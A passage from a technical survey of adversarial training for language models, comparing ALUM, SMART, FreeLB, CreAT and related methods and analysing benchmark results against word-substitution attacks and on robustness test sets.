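H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply D curves in each direction. A small random δ therefore produces a usable gradient. Multiplying δ by H stretches it most along the direction in which the prediction is most sensitive. For example, if there are two coordinates with curvatures of 10 and 1, a random start proportional to (1, 1) gives a gradient proportional to (10, 1), which points within six degrees of the most sensitive direction. Miyato and colleagues rescale this gradient to length ε and use it as the perturbation. More rounds would bring it closer to the most sensitive direction, but one was enough on their benchmarks, which is a precedent for ALUM's K = 1.

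They also compared the method with random noise of the same length. On MNIST, the error rate was 1.11% with no penalty, 0.84% with random noise and 0.64% with virtual adversarial training. When only 100 of the training images had labels, the error rate was 6.81% with random noise and 1.36% with virtual adversarial training. Random noise smooths the model equally in all directions, while virtual adversarial training concentrates on the direction with the greatest curvature.

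ALUM's published algorithm adds η times the gradient to the random start without first rescaling the gradient, a difference that may matter. Suppose a two-class BERT-base model, which uses 768 numbers per token, is undecided about a 50-token sentence and has a steep gradient of length 100. A typical step then changes δ by little more than 1% of its length. This makes the penalty roughly ten times larger than random noise would, while the worst perturbation within the limit would make it about twenty thousand times larger than random noise would. Code that rescaled the gradient would come much closer to the worst case. If the experiments followed the algorithm as printed, the perturbations were mostly random noise, shifted slightly in the adversarial direction. Liu and colleagues report no pre-training run with random noise alone, so their results don't show how much the adversarial direction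 contributed.

### Why the penalty suits masked-word prediction

BERT and RoBERTa learn by predicting hidden tokens. In "She left her ___ on the train", the hidden word might be "umbrella", but "phone" and "bag" fit just as well. A loss like FreeLB's would train the model to predict "umbrella" even under perturbation. ALUM's penalty, like SMART's, allows an uncertain prediction as long as the perturbation doesn't change it, so only the ordinary loss pushes the model towards "umbrella".

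Liu and colleagues write that the label-free penalty worked better than conventional adversarial training and that pre-training benefited from a larger α, but they give no figures for either comparison. The benefit of a larger α fits their explanation, since a penalty unaffected by doubtful labels can safely be given more weight.

### BERT from scratch

In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues pre-trained two BERT-base models on Wikipedia for a million steps each. One used the ordinary loss throughout, and the other, the ALUM model, added the penalty after the first 500,000 steps. Because the penalty takes extra time, they also trained a control with the ordinary loss for 1.6 million steps. They then fine-tuned all three models without perturbations. SQuAD v2.0 includes unanswerable questions, and AddSent is the harder of the two versions of Adversarial SQuAD.

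| Test | BERT | Control with longer training | ALUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v1.1 (F1) | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| SQuAD v2.0 (F1) | 76.5 | 77.8 | 80.2 |
| MNLI | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| ANLI, test set | 47.4 | 47.8 | 50.1 |
| Adversarial SQuAD, AddSent (F1) | 54.0 | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| HellaSwag, development set | 39.5 | 40.3 | 44.0 |

If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, an ordinary step takes the equivalent of 3 forward passes and an ALUM step 7. The ALUM run then takes the equivalent of 5.0 million forward passes and the control 4.8 million, so the control is fair. Extra training accounts for nearly half of the gain on SQuAD v1.1 (1.1 of 2.3 points), but much less of the gain on ANLI (0.4 of 2.7) and HellaSwag (0.8 of 4.5). On MNLI, ALUM pulled ahead of ordinary BERT once the penalty was switched on halfway through, and the gap kept widening.

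ALUM's gain over the control on ANLI shrank with each round of questions. ALUM scored 61.3 against the control's 57.7 on the first round, 45.9 against 43.7 on the second and 44.3 against 43.0 on the third. Each round has 1,000 to 1,200 test questions, so a single score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the differences on the later two rounds could be due to chance.

ALUM also helped on biomedical text, which differs considerably from Wikipedia. On three datasets, the F1 score for recognising named entities rose from 84.6 to 86.9, from 79.7 to 81.1 and from 75.7 to 76.5. Liu and colleagues compared ALUM only with ordinary BERT in these tests, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

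### Continuing RoBERTa's pre-training

RoBERTa had already been trained on 160 gigabytes of text, compared with 13 for the BERT models above. Liu and colleagues continued its pre-training for 100,000 steps on 82 gigabytes, about half of that text, which took a week on 32 GPUs. Ordinary continual pre-training barely changed RoBERTa-large's accuracy, which went from 90.2% to 90.3% on MNLI and from 96.4% to 96.3% on SST-2, the sentiment task in GLUE. With ALUM, the scores were 90.9% and 96.6%.

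On four other GLUE tasks, ALUM gained between 0.2 and 0.7 points. It made no difference on detecting duplicate questions, and on STS-B, where models rate how similar two sentences are, the score fell from 92.4 to 92.1. With the smaller RoBERTa-base, ALUM likewise gained 0.5 points on MNLI and lost 0.1 on STS-B.

Better fine-tuning can produce gains of this size on most of these tasks. With the better settings for ordinary fine-tuning from the previous section, RoBERTa-large came within 0.3 points of ALUM or beat it on MNLI, SST-2 and RTE. The control with ordinary continual pre-training makes it less likely that ALUM's gain on MNLI came from fine-tuning settings, assuming Liu and colleagues fine-tuned both models the same way. Still, SMART and R3F did at least as well on MNLI without a week of further pre-training.

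The largest gain reported for RoBERTa is on ANLI, where Liu and colleagues give test scores of 49.7 for RoBERTa-large and 57.0 for ALUM, but the two scores measure different things. The baseline comes from Nie and colleagues, who introduced ANLI. They report 53.7 for RoBERTa on the whole test set and 49.7 on just the questions by annotators whose work never appears in the training data. Liu and colleagues list 53.7 as a development score and 49.7 as the test score.

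On the whole test set, then, the gain is 3.3 points, not 7.3. But RoBERTa's scores on the three rounds, weighted by the number of questions in each, average 55.0, while Nie and colleagues report a total of 53.7. If the round scores are right, ALUM gained only 2.0 points.

| ANLI test questions | Model the annotators tried to fool | RoBERTa-large | ALUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | BERT | 73.8 | 72.3 |
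| Round 2 | RoBERTa | 48.9 | 52.1 |
| Round 3 | RoBERTa | 44.4 | 48.4 |

ALUM improved on the questions that annotators had written to fool RoBERTa (rounds 2 and 3), and did slightly worse on those written to fool BERT. Greater robustness could explain the improvement, but a simpler possible explanation is that any further pre-training changes which questions a model gets wrong. Nie and colleagues kept the questions that fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa got wrong, and those versions all started from the same pre-trained parameters, which further pre-training changes. A RoBERTa with ordinary continual pre-training might therefore also have improved on these questions. Liu and colleagues had trained such a model but report only its MNLI and SST-2 results.

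On the other two robustness sets, the gains were smaller for RoBERTa than for BERT. RoBERTa's F1 on AddSent rose from 72.3 to 75.5. These figures take the higher number in each pair of scores as F1, because the columns appear to be swapped. Its accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 85.0% to 86.2% on the development set, but only from 85.2% to 85.6% on the test set.

### Adding adversarial fine-tuning

The third experiment combined ALUM's continual pre-training with SMART's fine-tuning. Compared with ALUM followed by ordinary fine-tuning, the combination raised test accuracy from 93.0% to 93.4% on SNLI, an inference dataset built from image captions, and from 96.3% to 96.8% on SciTail, which uses science questions. It added 1.1 points on ANLI's development set, 0.7 on HellaSwag and 0.5 on SWAG.

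SMART therefore still helps slightly after adversarial pre-training. The comparison doesn't include RoBERTa with SMART fine-tuning alone, so it is harder to tell how much the pre-training adds to SMART. Jiang and colleagues had reached 56.9 on the ANLI test set with SMART, fine-tuning only on ANLI's own training set. ALUM scored 57.0 with ordinary fine-tuning on a larger mix of inference data, which is no real improvement.

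### Hard questions and actual attacks

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem of robustness with a program that had cut BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 95.6% to 6.8% by replacing words with near-synonyms. They did not test ALUM against this or any other attack, and they did not measure social bias. ALUM's higher scores on fixed sets of hard questions, like SMART's result on ANLI, are better evidence of generalisation than of resistance to attack.

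Other researchers have had little opportunity to fill this gap, because adversarial training takes so much computation to repeat. *InfoBERT* (2020), for instance, gives this as the reason for comparing its rival method with ALUM and SMART using the best scores in the original papers.

### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Adversarial training made the CIFAR10 network described earlier less accurate on unaltered photographs. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) concluded that the cause was the limited amount of training data. The network was large enough, since it classified all its training photographs correctly, even when they were perturbed, and it is possible to be both accurate and robust, since people are. They built a toy problem to show how limited data can cause the loss of accuracy.

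In the toy problem, the correct output is the whole number nearest the input, so its graph is a staircase. Nearly all the inputs are whole numbers, for which the line y = x is correct, and ordinary training finds this line from a few examples. Adversarial training also requires the output to stay at 3 for inputs such as 2.9 and 3.1, so the model must learn the steps. With 40 examples, it is badly wrong on steps missing from its training data, but with 25,000 the data covers every step and the model does better than the line.

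Raghunathan and colleagues then made the staircase flat, so that the correct output was the same everywhere. The robust solution was then also the simplest, and adversarial training helped at every sample size. It also helped on MNIST, most when there were few training images. Fine-tuning on text looks more like the flat case, since FreeLB and SMART gained most on tasks with only a few thousand examples, where adversarial training would have done the most harm if the problem were like the original staircase.

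A second paper, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020), shows the conflict in linear regression with more weights than examples, where training finds the smallest weights that fit the data. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 0), and the only training example has the input (0, 0, 1) and the output 0. Ordinary training returns (0, 0, 0), which is wrong only about the first weight. If we add a second example with the input (1, 1, 0) and its correct output, 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 0). The first weight is closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct, is now wrong.

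If the inputs are uncorrelated and the first two have average squares λ₁ and λ₂ in the test data, the extra example changes the error from λ₁ to (λ₁ + λ₂)/4. The error rises whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁, so an extra example can make the model worse even when it is correctly labelled. An adversarial perturbation can do the same.

Adversarial training can reduce robustness when there is very little training data. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) reports this for image classifiers trained on 20 or 50 pictures. With larger samples, adversarial training improved robustness.

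If a shortage of data causes the conflict, more data should help, even without labels. In robust self-training, researchers train an ordinary model on the labelled examples, use it to label a large unlabelled collection, and run adversarial training on both sets. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this removes the conflict in noiseless linear regression. On CIFAR10, robust self-training improved both accuracy and robustness compared with plain adversarial training, with the largest gains when labelled data was scarce.

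### Two untested explanations for ALUM

Liu and colleagues offer two hypotheses about why ALUM doesn't lose accuracy, and leave both to future work.

The first hypothesis is that unlabelled data in pre-training eases the conflict between robustness and generalisation. Earlier studies of the conflict had mostly trained on labelled examples, and robust self-training shows that unlabelled data can help. The hypothesis is plausible, because ALUM applies its penalty to gigabytes of text, whereas fine-tuning might use a few thousand sentences. But unlabelled data can't be the whole reason that adversarial training avoids the conflict on text, since FreeLB and SMART use only labelled data and also tend to raise accuracy on GLUE.

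The second hypothesis concerns the kind of perturbation. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) distinguishes two kinds for images. Realistic images occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel grids, and this part is called the data manifold. Ordinary adversarial perturbations leave the manifold almost at right angles and look like noise, while on-manifold perturbations stay within it. Stutz and colleagues produced on-manifold perturbations by altering the input to an image generator, which might make a letter bolder or remove the tail of a handwritten 8. Training on these perturbations improved accuracy on ordinary images, essentially because a mistake on a realistic image is a failure to generalise.

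Liu and colleagues suggest that perturbing embeddings may produce more on-manifold changes than perturbing raw inputs. This looks doubtful, because Stutz and colleagues needed a generator to keep their changes realistic, and ALUM has no such constraint. It can move every coordinate of every embedding separately, and the result generally doesn't correspond to any word. The evidence from Stutz and colleagues also comes entirely from images.

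A simpler possibility is that ALUM requires very little robustness. Its perturbations are limited to 0.00001 per coordinate, and a model can probably meet such a mild requirement without losing accuracy. An experiment with larger values of ε would test this, since accuracy should eventually fall, as it does on images.

### Robustness and unfamiliar text

That image experiment comes from *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (Yi, Hou and colleagues, 2021), a study of out-of-distribution generalisation, meaning accuracy on data from a different source than the training data. Yi, Hou and colleagues argue that this kind of generalisation is closely related to robustness, because a model whose loss barely changes under small shifts in the data should perform well on test data that differs from the training data only by such shifts.

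They turn this into a theorem. Let r be the greatest distance by which the inputs may shift, and let κ be the average over the training examples of the largest change in loss that a shift of up to 2r can cause. With probability at least 1 − q, the gap between the worst expected loss on shifted data and the training loss is at most

κ + M · √( [ (2d)^(2D/r² + 1) · log 2 + 2 log(1/q) ] / n )

Here n is the number of training examples, d the number of input dimensions, D the width of the region the data occupies and M the largest possible loss. A more robust model has a smaller κ, which lowers the bound. The second term shrinks as n grows, but very slowly for realistic inputs. With 1,000 dimensions and an exponent of only 3, n must exceed five billion before this term falls below M. The theorem gives a reason to expect a connection between robustness and generalisation, but no usable guarantee.

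Yi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on one kind of text, using FreeLB-style embedding perturbations, and tested it on another. The table shows results with perturbations limited in total length. All figures are accuracies except those for sentence similarity, which are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short review snippets (SST-2) | Full film reviews (IMDB) | 90.1 | 91.5 |
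| Full film reviews (IMDB) | Short review snippets (SST-2) | 87.0 | 88.5 |
| Inference, telephone calls | Inference, letters | 82.5 | 83.8 |
| Inference, telephone calls | Inference, face-to-face talk | 81.6 | 83.6 |
| Similarity, headlines | Similarity, news sentences | 62.1 | 64.5 |
| Similarity, news sentences | Similarity, headlines | 75.6 | 75.3 |
| Similarity, video captions | Similarity, image captions | 84.1 | 83.6 |

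Adversarial training improved the models' scores by 1.3 to 2.0 points on unfamiliar reviews and inference examples, but by at most 0.5 points on text similar to their training data.

The similarity results are mixed. For the model trained on video captions, Yi and colleagues point to a narrower gap between scores on familiar and unfamiliar text. The gap narrowed only because the score on familiar text fell further (from 98.6 to 97.5) than the score on unfamiliar text. The similarity data comes from STS-B, where ALUM also lost a little. Perhaps a penalty for changing predictions suits tasks with graded scores less well, but ALUM's losses are too small to tell.

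Yi and colleagues also varied the size of the perturbations on CIFAR10 photographs. As the perturbations grew, accuracy on photographs with blur, noise and other corruptions rose and then fell. Larger perturbations made the network more robust but less accurate on clean photographs, and eventually the loss of accuracy outweighed the gain in robustness.

The paper recommends adversarial pre-training as a starting point for later tasks, based on a second set of theorems. The bounds in these theorems include the term 2M · TV, where M is the largest possible loss and TV measures the difference between the pre-training data and the task data on a scale from 0 to 1. When TV exceeds 0.5, the bound is higher than M and therefore uninformative. TV is probably above 0.5 when the pre-training data is encyclopaedia articles and the task data is labelled sentence pairs.

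Yi and colleagues tested adversarial pre-training only on images. They pre-trained a network on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and fine-tuned it in the ordinary way on CIFAR10. Adversarial pre-training raised accuracy on corrupted photographs to about 70.7%, from 69.7% with ordinary pre-training. For text, the best evidence that adversarial pre-training helps with unfamiliar material is ALUM's result on biomedical names.

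Ordinary pre-training also appears to make language models more robust. Yi and colleagues perturbed the embeddings of three models with identical architecture and measured how far their final internal representations moved. The representations moved least in RoBERTa, which had the most pre-training, more in BERT, and most in a model with random parameters. This may be one reason ALUM's gains on AddSent and HellaSwag were smaller for RoBERTa than for BERT.

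### After ALUM

Four of ALUM's creators later built DeBERTa, a successor to BERT and RoBERTa with a different architecture. They used adversarial perturbations only in fine-tuning, not in pre-training. Their new version of virtual adversarial training is called scale-invariant fine-tuning (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *DeBERTa*).

A perturbation of fixed size affects some words more than others because their embeddings differ in length. A perturbation of length 0.1 changes an embedding of length 0.5 by a fifth, but an embedding of length 2 by only a twentieth. The differences in length are greater in larger models, and He et al. found that they made adversarial training unstable in models with billions of parameters. Their method normalises the embeddings to a common scale before adding the perturbation.

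He and colleagues used the method only on their largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and only on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. The model scored 89.9, compared with 89.8 for the human baseline and 89.3 for T5, which has 11 billion parameters. The contribution of scale-invariant fine-tuning to this score is unknown. They write that normalisation substantially improved the fine-tuned models, but they give no score without it and promise a fuller study later. DeBERTa's architecture explains at least part of its success, since smaller versions beat RoBERTa without any adversarial training.

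Other systems split training in the same way. *A Novel DeBERTa-based Model for Financial Question Answering Task* (2022) describes one that continued DeBERTa's pre-training on financial text with ordinary masked-word prediction, then used scale-invariant fine-tuning. The more recent *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* uses no perturbed training data. It removes the dominant directions of variation from each input's representation, and reports better robustness on eight datasets with little change in ordinary accuracy.

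In October 2026, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* took up adversarial pre-training again, in a theoretical study of much simpler models. It examines whether an adversarially pre-trained model can stay robust on new tasks without further adversarial training. The models are simplified, linear versions of the transformer, the architecture behind BERT and today's chat models. They classify points drawn from overlapping bell-shaped clusters, and learn each new task from examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters.

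In this setting, adversarial pre-training produces the best possible robustness on new tasks, which ordinary pre-training cannot do even with unlimited tasks and examples. However, the adversarially pre-trained model still trades accuracy for robustness, and it needs more examples in the prompt to make robust predictions than to make ordinary ones. At least in this simple case, moving adversarial training into pre-training does not remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness, although the first of ALUM's two hypotheses suggests that it might.

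## Embedding changes against word changes: two direct tests

FreeLB, SMART and ALUM all perturb embeddings, but the papers that introduced them report no attacks that change words. Two later studies ran such attacks. One found that embedding perturbation barely improves robustness and sometimes harms it, while the other found that one version of the method was the best defence on most tests. Differences in perturbation size probably explain much of this disagreement.

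### Seven training methods and four attacks

In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They used full reviews from IMDB and short snippets from MR, and compared ordinary fine-tuning with seven other methods.

Two of the methods add altered text before fine-tuning begins. SSMBA masks some words and has a language model fill the gaps. Back-translation translates a review into another language and back. Neither method picks its changes to raise the loss, so both are ordinary data augmentation, not adversarial training.

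During training, three methods replace words with ones that make the model's answer worse. A2T uses the gradient to find the most influential word and replaces it with a synonym. A2T-MLM and BERT-Attack take their replacements from a masked language model instead.

The remaining two methods perturb embeddings. PGD-AT adds the loss on a perturbed input to the ordinary loss. LDS adds a penalty for any change in the model's prediction, much as SMART and ALUM do. PGD-AT and LDS both take three steps to search for the perturbation and limit its length to 0.003.

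Altinisik and colleagues then attacked every model with four programs that replace words: TextFooler, BAE, A2T and PSO. In the table, attack success is the average percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better. The last two columns show accuracy on Yelp reviews, which none of the models was trained on.

| Training | Attack success, MR | Attack success, IMDB | Accuracy, MR | Accuracy, IMDB | Yelp, trained on MR | Yelp, trained on IMDB |
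|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0 | 63.8 | 85.3 | 93.5 | 87.1 | 91.2 |
| SSMBA | 60.3 | 61.0 | 85.2 | 93.5 | 87.7 | 91.2 |
| Back-translation | 56.5 | 41.6 | 85.0 | 93.4 | 87.8 | 91.5 |
| A2T | 56.1 | 59.5 | 83.6 | 92.6 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| A2T-MLM | 57.2 | 49.2 | 83.9 | 92.7 | 81.8 | 89.2 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.1 | 52.6 | 84.6 | 92.6 | 80.4 | 90.0 |
| LDS | 61.5 | 71.4 | 86.5 | 93.2 | 81.8 | 92.1 |
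| PGD-AT | 60.5 | 66.2 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 88.2 | 92.1 |

Altinisik and colleagues conclude that word-level training and augmentation improve robustness more, and that embedding perturbation improves generalisation more. The averages broadly support this. Replacing words during training made attacks less successful on both datasets, but it lowered accuracy everywhere, by up to 6.7 points on Yelp. Altinisik and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to replacements that change a review's meaning. On IMDB, word replacement took 19 to 20 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, while embedding perturbation took about twice as long.

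Back-translation, which uses no adversary, gave by far the best protection on IMDB, with almost no loss of accuracy.

PGD-AT was the only method to raise accuracy in all four tests, by 0.3 to 1.3 points. The gain on MR could be due to chance, since the usual test set has only about 1,000 snippets, which gives a score a standard error of about 1.1 points. LDS was less reliable, and its accuracy on Yelp fell by 5.3 points after training on MR. The generalisation finding therefore applies mainly to PGD-AT.

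The effect also varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On IMDB, PGD-AT reduced the success rate of the A2T attack from 59.5% to 43.0%, but TextFooler's rose from 80.6% to 94.7% and PSO's from 46.4% to 66.2%. On MR, the A2T attack succeeded less often after PGD-AT (20.9%) than after training on A2T's own substitutions (27.6%). A2T uses the gradient with respect to the embeddings to choose which words to replace, while TextFooler chooses them by deleting words and measuring how the model's score changes. Embedding training may have made that gradient less useful for choosing words without making the model much harder to fool in other ways.

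A linear model with one weight partly illustrates how PGD-AT and LDS differ. Suppose the inputs are 1 and −1, the correct outputs are 0.5 and −0.5, and the perturbation is fixed at 0.5. Ordinary regression finds the true weight, 0.5. Under the paper's formulas, PGD-AT gives 0.44 and LDS gives 0.40. The easiest way to reduce LDS's penalty is to make the model respond less to all inputs.

### What "more specialised" neurons means

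To explain the better generalisation, Altinisik and colleagues looked at individual neurons, the single numbers that make up a model's internal representations. They used a different task, labelling words by part of speech, because the same word can appear in both positive and negative reviews. For each part of speech, they found the five neurons most strongly associated with it, listed the words that activated those neurons most, and counted how many of the words were that part of speech. A neuron is more specialised if it responds mostly to words of one kind.

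For verbs such as "begins", four of the ten words matched in ordinary BERT and nine matched with PGD-AT. The words that didn't match in ordinary BERT included "teenage" and "evil". Across the eight categories in the published table, 46% of the words matched for ordinary BERT, 53% for LDS and 66% for PGD-AT.

These percentages are based on only 70 to 80 words per model, and some categories showed the opposite trend. For past-tense verbs, the match fell from five out of five to none with both embedding methods. The PGD-AT neurons picked out "expire", "face", "become", "exist" and "disagree", which are verbs but not in the past tense.

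In a second test, a linear classifier labelled words using only the ten highest-ranked neurons. It scored 34.2% with ordinary BERT, 35.3% with PGD-AT and 38.6% with LDS. LDS therefore showed the most specialisation, but it did much worse than PGD-AT on Yelp after training on MR, which is evidence against specialisation explaining generalisation. The neuron analysis found a real difference between the models, but it used a different task and did not test for a causal link, so it is weak evidence about why PGD-AT classified reviews better.

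### The benchmark of defences

In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared defences under identical attacks. Earlier papers had each set their own limits on the attacker, which made their figures hard to compare. Li and colleagues tested eleven defences on BERT, using IMDB and AG News, a collection of short news items sorted by topic.

They set four limits on every attack:

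- It could change at most 30% of the words in a news item or 10% of those in a film review, which is about 13 and 21 words on average.
- It could try at most 50 substitutes for each word.
- It could query the model at most 50 times for each word in the text.
- The altered text had to score at least 0.84 for similarity with the original, according to an automatic measure.

Defences that rely on a synonym list had to use a different list from the attacker's. The table shows accuracy on unaltered text and under two of the three attacks.

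| Defence | AG News, unaltered | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, unaltered | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Training on attacked text | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| Projected gradient descent | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
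| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

SAFER averages the model's predictions over many copies of the text in which words are randomly replaced with synonyms. FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' own modification of FreeLB, removes the limit ε on the perturbation and takes more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. The number and length of the steps still limit how large the perturbation can get.

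FreeLB++ had the highest accuracy under attack in every test except BERT-Attack on AG News, where it did slightly worse than ordinary FreeLB. It was also at least as accurate as every other defence on unaltered text. TextFooler still cut its accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 51.5%.

### Why the two studies differ

Both studies found that embedding perturbation slightly raises accuracy on unaltered text and that, with small perturbations, training on altered text can protect a model better, as it did against TextFooler on AG News. Their results differ most on IMDB, where projected gradient descent lowered TextFooler's success rate from 88.8% to 72.3% in Li and colleagues' benchmark but raised it from 80.6% to 94.7% in Altinisik and colleagues' study.

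Perturbation size is the best candidate explanation. Li and colleagues varied the perturbation limit, ε, on AG News. With projected gradient descent and ε = 0.01, accuracy under TextFooler was 21.8%, barely above the 19.1% of undefended BERT. It rose to 43.6% with ε = 0.1 and 45.2% with ε = 1. Altinisik and colleagues used a limit of 0.003, less than a third of the smallest value Li and colleagues tested, so one would expect a lack of robustness.

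Accuracy on unaltered text peaked at five steps, but accuracy under attack kept rising until ten steps with projected gradient descent and thirty with FreeLB. Smaller perturbations therefore seem better for generalisation and larger ones for robustness.

None of this explains why TextFooler succeeded more often after adversarial training than against ordinary BERT. A perturbation too small to help should leave the success rate roughly unchanged. Neither study reports how much these results vary between training runs, so some of the rise may be noise.

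Differences in attack limits don't settle the matter either. A cap on word changes helps the defender, but TextFooler did better against undefended BERT in the capped benchmark than in Altinisik and colleagues' tests. With a cap, though, a score measures how hard a model is to fool more than whether it can be fooled. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, gave attackers up to 512 rounds of edits on models that rank search results. Attacks that used the gradient to swap tokens succeeded every time against the models that retrieve passages, however those models had been trained. Better training only increased the number of edits needed.

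Altinisik and colleagues' study uses A2T both as a training method and as an attack, so its choice of synonyms favours word-level training. In the benchmark, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News was 46.6% when it shared the attacker's synonyms and 31.8% when it didn't. A real attacker is unlikely to use only the defender's synonyms. Back-translation did not have this advantage, which makes its result on IMDB more impressive.

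Larger perturbations don't work everywhere. *SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024) retested FreeLB++ on MR with similar attack limits. BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose only from 13.8% to 16.4%, and its accuracy on unaltered text fell from 86.0% to 84.2%. Training with A2T did not improve accuracy under TextFooler. SemRoDe's own method, which trains on attacked text and penalises differences between the model's internal representations of clean and attacked examples, reached about 39%. This suggests that how a model is trained on altered words matters as much as whether training includes them.

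### CreAT: perturbations that move the representation

As the opening section described, Wu and colleagues found that perturbations chosen to raise the loss sometimes fool only the small classifier on top of BERT. Their remedy, CreAT, also chooses the perturbation by how far it moves the contextual representation, the set of vectors that the main body of the model produces after each token has taken in information from its neighbours:

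δ* = argmax over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ L(θ, x + δ, y) − τ · S(h(x), h(x + δ)) ]

Here h(x) is the contextual representation of the embeddings x, and S is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The weight τ sets how much the search cares about moving the representation. With τ = 0, the formula reduces to ordinary adversarial training. The model then trains on an equal mix of the clean and the perturbed loss:

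min over θ of E [ ½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + δ*, y) ]

Suppose one perturbation raises the loss to 0.9 but leaves the similarity at 0.95, while another raises the loss to only 0.7 but cuts the similarity to 0.6. Ordinary adversarial training picks the first because its loss is higher. With τ = 1, CreAT subtracts the similarity from the loss, which gives 0.9 − 0.95 = −0.05 for the first and 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.10 for the second. It therefore picks the second, so the whole network can learn from it.

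In fine-tuning, with ε = 0.1 and one or two steps, CreAT raised BERT-base's average on five harder tasks from 56.3 to 58.3, while FreeLB and SMART left it almost unchanged. On MNLI, CreAT did no better than FreeLB and SMART. Removing the loss term from CreAT's objective and keeping only the similarity term lowered MNLI accuracy to 83.5%, below the 84.3% of ordinary fine-tuning, but still helped on dialogue and commonsense tasks. Different tasks apparently benefit from different parts of the objective.

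The best-known results come from Wu and colleagues, who continued pre-training DeBERTa-large with CreAT and then fine-tuned it as usual. Its score rose from 59.1 to 61.1 on AdvGLUE and from 68.1 to 69.3 on ANLI.

The AdvGLUE gain was uneven across tasks. DeBERTa-large improved by 5.6 points on sentiment, 7.1 on duplicate questions and 3.9 on matching questions to answers. It got slightly worse on both versions of MNLI and lost 6.9 points on RTE. A plain average of the six accuracies rose by 1.2 points, compared with the official gain of 2.0. On ANLI, most of the improvement came from the third and hardest round, where accuracy rose from 60.4% to 62.3%.

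Wu and colleagues report no DeBERTa-large model with the same amount of ordinary extra pre-training, so these gains may come partly from the additional training. They did run that control for BERT-base, which scored 35.4 on AdvGLUE's development set without extra pre-training, 36.4 with ordinary extra pre-training and 39.1 with CreAT. About a quarter of CreAT's gain therefore came from training longer. Fine-tuning with FreeLB, which needed no extra pre-training, reached 37.6.

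In the same continual pre-training set-up, CreAT raised BERT-base's later HellaSwag score by 1.2 points over ordinary pre-training, while FreeLB raised it by 0.1. A plausible cause of CreAT's advantage is that developers discard the layer that predicts masked words before they fine-tune a model, so any robustness confined to that layer is lost.

As with SMART and ALUM, these scores come from fixed test sets, not new attacks. Formento and colleagues object that CreAT still limits the length of the perturbation, although word-level attacks aren't bound by that limit.

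### What a small vector change can stand for

Replacing a word swaps its embedding for another word's, usually a much larger change than the perturbations used in training. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the distance from each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, to its nearest neighbour, measured as the largest difference in any one coordinate. This distance was 0.030 for the closest pair and 0.106 for the median token.

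SMART and ALUM limit the change in each coordinate to 0.00001, which is 3,000 times less than the distance between the closest pair. The limit of 0.003 in Altinisik and colleagues' experiments would cover at most a tenth of that distance, even if the whole perturbation went into one token. These ratios are only a rough guide because other models scale their embeddings differently, but the gap is too large for the exact scale to matter much.

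A larger perturbation can turn a word into another one, but the new word may not be a suitable replacement. Formento and colleagues ran about 30 large steps of FreeLB++ on a news item that said Tiger Woods had "already lost out on the majors". When they converted the perturbed embeddings back into the nearest tokens, the passage read "strong lost partners love the majors". Results got worse when they trained with enough steps to change tokens often.

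*Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) partly solves this problem by allowing perturbations only in the directions of existing words. The result can be read as a substitution, although the perturbed embedding still typically lies between words. GenerAT, covered in the next section, instead uses a generator to write the replacement words.

An embedding change can still have the same effect on a model as a word change. In *PerturbScore*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2023) altered words in news items and film reviews and measured how far each alteration shifted BERT's output. They then searched for the smallest embedding change that shifted the output equally far. A change of length 0.2 or less was enough in 86% to 90% of the matched cases for random word changes, and in just over half for TextFooler's changes.

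Such small vectors suffice because they can move every token at once, each in its most damaging direction. A word swap moves a few tokens a long way, and only to existing words. Training against the vector makes the model less sensitive near the original text, and this can also help with words further away if the model behaves similarly there. FreeLB-trained models shifted less under both word and vector changes. But Li, Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a similar effect does not make the two kinds of perturbation the same in nature. A model could become stable near the original sentence and still be fragile to the particular substitute an attacker chooses.

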